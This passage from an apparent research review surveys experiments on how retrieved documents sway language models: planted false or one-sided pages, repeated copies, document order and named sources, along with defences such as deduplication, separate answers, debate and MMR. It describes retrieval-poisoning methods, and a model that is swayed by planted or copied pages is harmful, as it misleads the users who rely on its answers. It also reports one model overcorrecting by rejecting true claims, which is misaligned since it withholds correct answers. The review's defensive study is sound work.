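The absolute rates are less dependable than the gap. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate check on 500 trivia questions with compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Under the soft instruction, Llama adopted the planted answer 50.5% of the time, roughly double its 26% in the main experiment. The passages, question selection and scoring all differed between the two experiments, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. How often a model is misled in one experiment is a poor guide to how often another system will be.

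### When following the document is the right choice

Whether a switch is a mistake depends on how reliable the document is compared with the model's memory. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's memory is right on 80% of such questions, the documents are right on 95%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that memory is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

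so the model should follow the document. *RAG-Stress* would nevertheless give a model that always did so a misleading rate of 100%, because every edited passage in it is wrong. Kortukov's experiment, where every document is right, would give the same model a perfect score. Judging a model's policy takes both kinds of test, plus some idea of how often the documents are wrong in practice.

The check on 500 questions tested both false and accurate passages. On questions the models had answered correctly alone, switching from the soft to the strict instruction raised the adoption of planted answers by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. When Zhou and colleagues supplied accurate passages for questions the models had got wrong, Llama corrected 72.4% of its answers under the soft instruction and 70.4% under the strict one, while Qwen corrected about 73% under both. So the strict instruction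 led these two models to adopt more false answers without measurably helping them correct their own errors.

One-sided retrieval changes this calculation, because the 95% applies to documents picked without regard to their conclusion. The figure could be far lower for pages found with a slanted query.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models different tasks that used the same facts. They selected questions with more than one acceptable answer where a model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the other. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's answer is that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

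In one task, the model was told to ignore everything it had received and answer from its own belief. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding about coherent text, and extends it to a much stronger model explicitly told to disregard the passage.

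In these percentages, "correct" means matching the model's own earlier answer. The rival answer may be just as defensible, so the percentages don't measure accuracy in the ordinary sense. They do show that an instruction to set a document aside doesn't reliably remove its influence. In Sun and colleagues' tests, firmer wording helped little. When given a plausible contradiction, Mistral 7B kept its own answer 15% of the time under a neutral instruction and 23% under a forceful one.

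GPT-5.2's own knowledge also affected its answers when the prompt required it to answer from the passage alone. It did about 31 points worse with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. Contradictions had little effect only when the task was to copy a sentence out of the passage, which requires almost no knowledge.

Passages that gave reasons for their answer were more persuasive. Sun and colleagues rewrote the plausible contradictions to explain why their answer was right and the model's was wrong. When instructed to ignore the passage, Mistral 7B kept its own answer in 18% of cases with the plain version and 6% with the explanation. Real one-sided pages tend to give reasons, so tests that only swap a name or a number may understate their influence.

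Another task supplied two passages, one supporting each answer, and asked for a reply that reflected both. The models mostly named only one answer. When the contradiction was plausible, four of the five open models each selected exactly the two correct options in at most 1.3% of replies. GPT-5.2 probably did much the same, since its F1 score was 59.7 and naming only one of two correct answers scores about 67. Supplying both sides therefore does not ensure that the reply will mention both.

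The study also showed that when a language model grades such experiments, as many researchers have it do, the model's own knowledge can affect the grades. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). One example asked whether a toothache can be treated at home. The response gave the expected answer, yes, but repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although it had been instructed not to check facts.

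### Is retrieval worse than no retrieval?

Edited trivia passages are artificial, and a retriever might rarely return anything like them. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more natural test, RAGuard. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. The model has to decide whether each claim is true or false. About half are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

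Zeng and colleagues compared four conditions: no documents, the closest document from the whole collection, the five closest, and only documents they had labelled misleading. The prompts included a warning that the material might be irrelevant or wrong.

| Model | No documents | Closest document | Closest five | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
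| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models tested did best without documents. With ordinary retrieval, most of the losses in the table are a few points, although DeepSeek R1 lost 12 with five documents. Retrieving more documents brings in more misleading ones, which partly explains the losses. The closest document was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and at least one of the closest five was misleading for 44.8%.

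The last column shows larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues called a document misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so they selected documents that had already fooled a model. Only 788 of the claims have such a document, and those claims may be harder than average, while the figures without documents cover the full set. There is no check of how the models answer those 788 claims without documents, so we can't tell whether a document changed an answer or the model would have been wrong anyway. Replies that matched none of the offered options also counted as errors, so a model would lose points for declining to judge.

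Even so, the misleading documents resemble real one-sided material more closely than an edited trivia passage does. Many mislead through framing, omission or opinion. In one example, a commenter merely doubted a claim, and the model treated the doubt as factual evidence. In another, the document contradicted the claim only because it described a different year.

A human comparison used 64 examples and four people. The two with PhD-level training in related fields were about as accurate with documents as without, and the two with little political knowledge were more accurate with them. This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. The misleading documents were also labeled that way because they had fooled GPT-4, which gave the people an advantage on those examples.

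### Health questions with one helpful or harmful page

*RAGuard* mixes useful pages with a lot of irrelevant chatter, whereas *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* isolates the effect of a single page. It uses 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as duct tape for warts. Expert assessors had already labelled real web pages for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical consensus). The researchers added false pages that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model's answers to neutrally worded questions matched the medical consensus.

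| Model and topic | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Invented false page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general health | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5, general health | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, general health | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% | 20.7% |

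The experiment included questions that models got wrong unaided, but the drops in accuracy are too large for those errors to explain. GPT-5 answered roughly four in five general health questions correctly without a page and fewer than half correctly after reading one harmful page. The figures without a page are rough because each is based on 22 or 27 questions, so one question changes a figure by about four percentage points.

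A helpful page improved every result in the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gained 27 points on general health from one good page. Models defer to helpful pages as they do to misleading ones, so telling them to distrust their documents would lose much of this benefit.

GPT-5 was about as accurate on COVID-19 as on general health without a retrieved page, but a harmful page lowered its accuracy by 6 points on COVID-19 and 38 on general health. The researchers suggest that developers trained the models harder against COVID-19 misinformation. The harmful pages also came from different collections, news articles for COVID-19 and general web text for the rest, which could explain some of the gap. Either way, the unaided check used to sort questions into known and unknown shows little about whether a model will keep a correct answer when a page contradicts it.

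The invented pages lowered accuracy far more than the real harmful ones. When a language model had only reworded existing harmful pages, GPT-4.1 still answered about 60% of the general health questions correctly. According to the researchers, a writer who starts from the question and the desired answer can make a fluent, confident case, while a reworded web page keeps the awkwardness of its source.

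Amirshahi extended the work to claim verification, testing five models on a set of scientific claims about COVID-19 and a set of news rumours. In both sets, the models frequently reversed their verdict when the supplied evidence switched between supporting and opposing the claim.

### From single facts to contested questions

All of these experiments compare the model's response with a reference answer, which can be the truth, a planted falsehood or the model's earlier reply. Most disputed questions have no such answer. In the rent-control example, the accurate pages might not contradict anything the model knows, so the model may not change its answer in a way that the misleading rate would capture. Experiments with true but slanted documents have to measure the model's stance instead.

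The rates from trivia experiments may not apply to contested questions. A model has a definite memory of how many neurons the brain contains, which can help it reject a false figure. On whether rent control works, it may have only a loose collection of arguments for both sides. That could make it easier to sway, or more likely to mention both sides whatever it reads. The trivia results can't show which of these happens.

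*RAG-Stress* also requires each answer to be a short phrase with no explanation, so a model that detects something odd in the passage cannot report it. A search assistant usually writes several paragraphs, and could give the document's figure while warning that other sources disagree. The short format makes switches easy to count, but the count does not distinguish a model that would have added that warning from one that fully accepted the document.

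## Experiments on the number, repetition, order and source of documents

Searches on disputed questions often return pages that disagree. If seven pages are in favor of rent control and three are against it, the model has to decide how much weight to give each one. A careful reader would ask how good each page's evidence is and whether the pages are independent. Since 2024, researchers have varied the number of documents, their wording, their order and the names attached to them to find out what models respond to instead.

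### Relevance and signs of credibility

In an early version of this test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. They then showed a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supports.

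The five models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude Instant, responded mainly to how closely a passage matched the question. Adding an opening line that repeated the question and said the text was about it raised win rates substantially. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more confident, mostly had no effect or lowered win rates. The added line contained no evidence, so it should not have changed the answer, although it is reasonable to prefer a passage that addresses the question.

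Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each passage on its own, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so they did not reliably predict which passages would sway the models.

These models are now several generations old, and the prompt told them to use only the supplied text and to answer yes or no. If newer models also favour the pages that most closely match the question, this would make one-sided retrieval worse. A retriever already tends to favour pages that share a question's slant, and the model would then select for that slant again.

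### Majorities and paraphrases in GroupQA

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended the design from pairs of passages to groups. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. GPT-4o wrote the questions, the pages came from Google, and two language models labelled each page's stance. The four main models tested were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, a DeepSeek R1 model with 8 billion parameters and a version of Gemini 2.5. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

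After reading all the documents for a question, the models agreed with the majority of them in 68% to 73% of cases. A model may have already held the majority view before reading, so these figures don't measure how often the documents persuaded it. Llama changed its answer on only 12.1% of questions. If that figure comes from the same full sets of documents, Llama must have agreed with the majority on at least 57% of questions before reading.

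To test repetition, Naphade randomly selected 200 questions and gave the models only documents that opposed their initial answer, up to ten at a time. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Model | Answers flipped, distinct documents | Answers flipped, paraphrases | Documents per flip, distinct | Documents per flip, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
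| DeepSeek R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers, but each flip took more documents on average. These results are compatible because the average covers only the questions where the model changed its answer. Suppose distinct documents flip 60 answers out of 100, after 1.3 documents on average. If paraphrases flip the same 60 equally fast, plus ten more that take five documents each, the flip rate rises to 70% and the average rises to about 1.8. Llama's results also show a real difference in speed. Distinct documents flipped more of its answers when it had read only one or two, and paraphrases flipped more as the set grew.

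Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement, but the comparison between paraphrases and distinct documents may overstate this. An average GroupQA question has fewer than five documents on each side, so many questions couldn't supply ten distinct opposing documents, while a language model can write any number of paraphrases. In longer sets, the paraphrases would have more chances to flip an answer. Some of the distinct documents also contain almost no argument. For example, one document labelled "no" on whether the diamond industry helps mining regions develop is just an entry from a list of references.

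Repetition had less influence when the context already contained one document for each side. The models then needed more evidence before they changed their answers, and distinct documents influenced Llama more than paraphrases did. In some tests, paraphrases still influenced the smaller models more than distinct documents did.

Naphade also asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. A random guess among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so Llama's explanations contained some information, but a user couldn't rely on them to find out what had influenced the answer. Some of the misses may be near-ties, since removing one of several similar documents changes little.

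The paper's text gives the average rise in Llama's probability of "yes" after reading as 0.074, but its table shows a rise of only 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688. The paper also gives two different sizes for the initial pool of questions, 1,948 and 1,883. Neither discrepancy affects the flip rates.

A further discrepancy weakens the paper's claim that larger models resist evidence more. Naphade reports the average size of the change in probability, whether up or down, as 0.0074 for Llama and 0.075 for DeepSeek. This average can't be smaller than the net change, but the table gives DeepSeek's net change as 0.078. The reported figures may therefore be net changes, in which moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. That would explain how Llama could reverse 12% of its answers while seeming to move by less than one percentage point. A separate trend line, fitted to ten models, predicts a change of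 about 0.12 for a model of Llama's size, which is 16 times the reported figure.

### Exact copies

Repetition in news often comes from reprints. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the matches in a labelled sample came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

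They then tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. The claims were about invented people and came from invented outlets, so the models could not rely on anything memorized in training. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims. The table shows how often each model accepted them after reading reports. For the last column, a note told the models that all three reports were reprints of one wire story.

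| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Copies had a very large effect on the two small models. Gemini Flash already accepted claims from a single report, so copies could have little further effect. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which was not statistically significant, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Responding to differently worded reports is more sophisticated than counting copies, but it is still easy to exploit because anyone can ask a language model to reword a story three times.

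The number of outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 62%. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three, and the reason is unclear. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for Phi-4, since three copies mixed with seven unrelated reports persuaded it as often as three copies alone.

Gemini Pro overcorrected in response to the note. If it had counted the three reprints as one source, it would have accepted the claims 64% of the time, the same rate as after one report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

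### Comparing models with the exact answer

The reprint experiment shows that copies change judgments, but it doesn't establish how confident a model should have been. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* provides that standard with puzzles that have an exact answer. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states the starting probability, the reports' reliability and how strongly errors are correlated among reports from the same source. Bayes' rule gives the right probability, and the researchers compared models' answers with it in 2,976 puzzles.

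The puzzles range from independent reports to pure copies. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three reports when their errors are independent, as 1.70 or 1.27 at the two intermediate levels, and as one when they always share the same error.

All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability. Both models also gave paraphrases of a report almost the same weight as copies of it.

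Smaller or older models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports a weight of about 3.9 when they were independent, 2.6 and 2.2 at the middle levels, and 2.9 when they were copies. It therefore counted one copied report almost as three. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B gave copies weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

The best models of late 2026 can combine dependent reports correctly when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other, so the double counting seen in earlier experiments is not a fixed property of language models. Ordinary search results don't include that information. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol did so in 435. The other answers aren't all errors, since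 the models no longer had the numbers needed for the exact answer, but the near-perfect scores clearly depended on having those numbers.

A model may also fail to account for shared origins that it can identify. One clinical trial often produces several papers. A later analysis of the STRIVE trial, for example, adds less independent support than the separate ARISE trial does. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can correctly identify that two papers come from the same trial when asked directly, yet still give the second paper too much weight when assessing the evidence.

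*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that the content and reliability of reports can't, in general, determine how to combine them. As with the five supplement articles, copies and independent reports can look identical yet justify different probabilities, so careful reading is sometimes not enough and the model needs to know where the reports came from.

### Document boundaries and order

Software decides where one document ends and the next begins before a model reads the text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether these boundaries matter. They showed small open models (Qwen3 8B and 4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral 7B) the same 160 words as either one record or four.

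Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced that probability by 9 to 32 points. The words and their order stayed the same, so the changes came from how the text was divided into records.

Part of the effect came from the extra headings and labels that four records require. In a stricter test, both versions had the same six labelled slots and the same length. Spreading the words over four slots still increased their influence in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 13 points. Cutting one long report into several chunks can therefore give it extra weight, even if the system never retrieves a duplicate.

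The order of the documents can matter more than the boundaries between them. Liu and colleagues invented pairs of products and wrote four records in support of one product, each based on a separate data source. Keeping the four records separate, rather than merging them, raised Qwen3 8B's preference for that product by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. The average was a drop of only 4 points because the two effects nearly cancelled out.

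GroupQA shows a much smaller order effect when the model likewise has all the evidence in front of it. With one document on each side, every model was more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%. Order may have influenced the product choices more because the products were invented and the models had no prior views on them, whereas the models in GroupQA had prior views on real questions. The two experiments also used different models and measures, so it is hard to predict the size of the effect in a new system.

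Experimenters can cancel order effects by running every test in both orders and averaging the results. A deployed system normally shows the model the documents in only one order, which the retriever usually sets by relevance.

### Named sources

The experiments on relevance and on GroupQA left out publishers' names, which usually appear in search results and can sway a model's choice even when the text doesn't change. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. In the controlled tests, each model chose between articles with the same meaning but different named sources.

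The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model read three articles about an event and picked one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the choices largely followed the names, so articles with a right-leaning perspective were picked more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

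Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics and 19% of the time on computer vision. Other preferences depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle.

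An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Instructions worked better when they named something to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when asked to prioritize price, up from 48%. The news experiment measures which article a model selects, so it doesn't show how a model would answer a question from three articles that disagree.

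Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source of information affects which facts 13 open models favour. They wrote pairs of tables that gave conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organization, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. This order mostly held when the models could say that the question had no answer.

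When a government agency contradicted a social media account and the account's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from favouring the agency to favouring the account. Their preferences shifted by 30 percentage points on average, even though both tables came from the same account. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts supplied the tables. When a single table credited both accounts, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency, so repeating the text affected them far more than adding a second account as a source.

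Schuster and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B followed copies from a single outlet, which seems to contradict the reprint experiment, where the same model ignored them. However, one task let the model reject an unfamiliar claim as false, while the other required it to choose between two equally plausible answers. Repetition may matter more when little else separates the answers.

Attributing a claim to well-known news outlets can make models less likely to accept it. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets, Phi-4's acceptance of the false claims fell from 90% to 55%, and Gemini Pro's fell from 76% to 50%. Acceptance may have fallen because identical wording from three rival organizations looked suspicious.

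### Telling the model how to weigh documents

Schuster and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, instructing the models to assess the credibility of each source and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to the preferences they had shown without the repetition.

A more specific instruction can make a good model less accurate. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, one prompt told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it exactly. This did no harm when the reports were copies, but when the reports' errors were independent, the two models discarded real evidence and their probabilities were typically about 21 percentage points from the right answer. For Haiku, which overcounted, the same instruction cut the typical error on copies from about 18 points to 3, but increased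 it when the reports were independent. The instruction's effect depends on both the model and the material, so a developer would need to test it on examples with known answers.

Training can also reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In a comparison between a government source and an unnamed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and invented tables, and may not carry over to ordinary web pages.

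### Removing copies before the model reads

Software can instead group the copies and pass on one report from each group. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which a model decides which claims to learn. When the model received only one report from each detected group, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

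The benefit depends on finding the copies. A program that compares runs of words found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Another test flags a later article as a copy if it contains no new names, numbers or dates. It caught 91% of the articles reworded by Phi-4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it recognized only 17% of cases in which two real news articles drew on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

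Running both tests on real articles that contained planted claims reduced Phi-4's acceptance rate for false claims from 57–67% to 9% for copied articles and 14% for reworded ones. The rate fell only to 34% when the rewriter also invented details. Neither test helps when two outlets agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

### Flagging conflicts, separate answers and debate

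Other methods change how the model combines the documents, for example by having it look for disagreement before it answers. In GroupQA, the models detected conflicts between documents at least 89.8% of the time and identified each document's stance at least 76.2% of the time, though they were less accurate about stance when the set was highly one-sided. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) found that asking models to reason explicitly about conflicts improved their responses, although much room for improvement remained. A conflict warning is useful to a reader who would otherwise see only one answer, but it doesn't show how much weight each side deserves.

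RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a misleading passage can't influence how the model reads the others. If one passage out of ten is malicious, the answers from the other nine can outweigh the answer from that one. In some cases, the method can guarantee a sound answer if the number of malicious passages is small enough.

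But separate answers don't solve the problem of copies. If seven pages repeat one landlord report and three describe independent studies of tenants, a simple vote favors the landlords 7 to 3, even though they have only one original source against three. In the simulated news stream, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, since many true stories had just one or two reports. Counting each group of copies as one report still let in 57% of the copied falsehoods. The program missed 8% of copies, so when a claim had ten copies, there was a good chance that at least one would look like a new source.

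In MADAM-RAG, a debate method from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), each document goes to a separate instance of the model. The instances debate over several rounds, and another model combines their answers. This gives a minority document a better chance than a vote does, because the instance assigned to it can point out flaws in the others. The researchers found that the method still struggled, especially when some answers had much more supporting evidence than others.

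All of these methods start from the documents the retriever supplied. In the rent-control example, all five pages attack rent control, so a check for conflicts would correctly find none. Five separate answers would agree, and a debate would have no one to defend the tenants' side. Removing copies might reduce the five pages to two, which should lower the model's confidence, but both would still contain only the landlords' case.

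A model can't fully solve this by reasoning better about the same pages, because it can't tell from them whether the search left anything out. It might recall some objections from its parametric memory, or a record of the search might show that it was slanted. Otherwise, the missing studies can enter the answer only if the system searches again.

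## Experiments with slanted collections and with balanced retrieval

The missing studies may already be in the collection, a few places below the cut-off. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) collects 3,208 debatable questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, and lists the main positions on each, usually one for and one against. The best retriever's top five passages covered every position on about 40% of the questions. But the combined top 100 passages from each of four other retrievers, all searching the same snapshot of the web, covered every position on 89% of the questions. Five passages are enough to cover two or three positions, so most of the failures came from ranking rather than from gaps in the web.

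When the top five results covered only one side, it was usually the supporting side. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) reports the same lean in a collection deliberately balanced between supporting and opposing documents. One-sided retrieval also predates assistants built on language models. In *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, Spina and Croft (2021) studied search systems meant to return arguments for and against a claim. The systems typically returned one-sided results, and those that found the most relevant arguments were not always the most balanced.

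Chen and Choi's percentages are approximate because a small language model judged which positions each passage contained, and two people making the same judgments agreed only moderately with each other.

### Adding accurate one-sided documents

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when someone adds true but slanted documents to a collection. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. The collection already held human-written arguments for both sides of each topic and neutral encyclopedia text. They added documents arguing in favor to one copy of the collection and documents arguing against to another.

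If a topic has N debate documents and someone plants n more, the planted share is n / (N + n). Planting two, four, five or seven documents per topic gave average shares of 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% and 18.9%. These shares count only the debate documents on each topic. Even at the highest level, the 294 planted documents made up less than 1% of the whole collection, which had more than 50,000 documents.

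Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five top-ranked documents, and GPT-5 mini labelled the stance of each answer.

| Planted share of a topic's debate documents | Stance score, supporting documents added | Stance score, opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | -0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | -0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | -0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | -0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that, among 209 usable answers, those supporting the claim outnumbered those opposing it by 78. With nothing planted, the score was +0.043. The smallest share of planted supporting documents moved it by only 0.07, which could be chance. The steady growth at higher shares is much harder to attribute to chance.

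Four other models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) also shifted in the direction of the planted documents. At the highest share, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents and from -0.095 to -0.424 with opposing ones. Gemma shifted least towards opposition and had the most refused or blocked answers.

The prompt probably made these shifts larger. It restricted the model to the retrieved documents and didn't allow it to refuse or to say that the documents were insufficient. The model therefore couldn't add a missing argument from its parametric memory or warn the user that one side was absent. An assistant with looser instructions might be less affected.

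### How a small share grows

At the highest level, planted supporting documents made up 18.9% of a topic's debate documents but 35% of what the model read (1.74 of five documents). For opposing documents, the second figure was 28% (1.42 of five).

Much of this concentration happens when the retriever ranks the collection. Five documents drawn at random from the top 20 included 1.27 planted supporting ones on average, which implies that about a quarter of the top 20 were planted. The share was even higher in the top five, possibly because every planted document was short and argued one side of the topic. The human-written documents ranged from a few words to 361 words, and a long text that covers several points may match any one question less closely. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

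A context of five documents is also small enough for one or two additions to shift the balance between the sides. If the 3.26 documents that were not planted split evenly, the model reads about 3.4 documents in favour and 1.6 against, a ratio of about two to one.

### Variety is not balance

Many retrieval systems offer a setting that is meant to reduce repetition, and it might seem to solve this problem too. The usual method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998. It builds the list one document at a time, trading a document's relevance against its similarity to documents already chosen. At each step it picks

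$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in R \setminus S} \left[ \lambda \, \mathrm{Sim}(d, q) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{d_j \in S} \mathrm{Sim}(d, d_j) \right]$$

where R is the set of candidates, S is the set already chosen and q is the question. The first term rewards closeness to the question. The second subtracts a penalty for resembling the most similar document already on the list. A λ of 1 gives plain relevance ranking, and Yang and colleagues used 0.5.

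The MMR formula has no term for stance. Suppose a system must choose five of six documents on whether cities should cap rents, and λ is 0.5. Document A has the highest relevance, so MMR selects it first. Document B supports rent caps and resembles A because both discuss condominium conversions. Every other pair of documents has a similarity of 0.40.

| Document | Position on rent caps | Relevance | Similarity to A | MMR score once A is chosen |
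|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: owners convert flats to condominiums | Against | 0.90 | – | – |
| B: a cap and a limit on conversions kept tenants in their homes | For | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C: owners put off repairs | Against | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| D: builders put up fewer flats | Against | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| E: tenants stay in flats that no longer suit them | Against | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F: the city spends more on enforcement | Against | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

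MMR picks C next, then D, E and F. The scores stay the same throughout, because no later choice resembles a remaining document more closely than A resembles B. Plain relevance ranking would have kept B. The five documents MMR chooses each make a different point, but all oppose rent caps.

*Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with real data, on a question about how survey respondents perceive corruption in institutions. MMR repeatedly chose responses expressing three of the four viewpoints and left out the people who saw no corruption. The researchers trained a selector to predict how much new coverage each candidate would add to the documents already chosen, and its selections covered all four viewpoints. Across four benchmarks, however, it beat the best alternative by at most 4.7 percentage points.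 Training it required examples with labelled viewpoints, and the main figures measure what reaches the context rather than what the model then writes.

In Chen and Choi's experiments, MMR improved coverage in four of eight combinations of retriever and collection, but in all eight it lowered the share of passages that expressed any of the listed positions. Another method had GPT-4 write several possible positions, searched for each one separately and merged the results. This improved coverage in six of the eight, probably because retrievers tend to return passages that share the query's stance. This tendency is harmful when a user's wording is slanted, but it helps this method find passages for each position.

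MMR does better at reducing redundancy, which it was designed to do. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) found that MMR and similar methods harmed relevance and answer quality when the candidates contained few near-duplicates, but helped on questions that needed several pieces of evidence once many near-duplicates were added. The researchers recommend diversifying only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires.

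One question in the study needed two articles, on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on George V. Plain ranking returned the honours lists for five different years. MMR removed the repetition but added less relevant articles, such as one on Edward VII, and still missed the one on George V. The study's questions are factual, so it doesn't test balance between opposing views.

### Comparing the remedies

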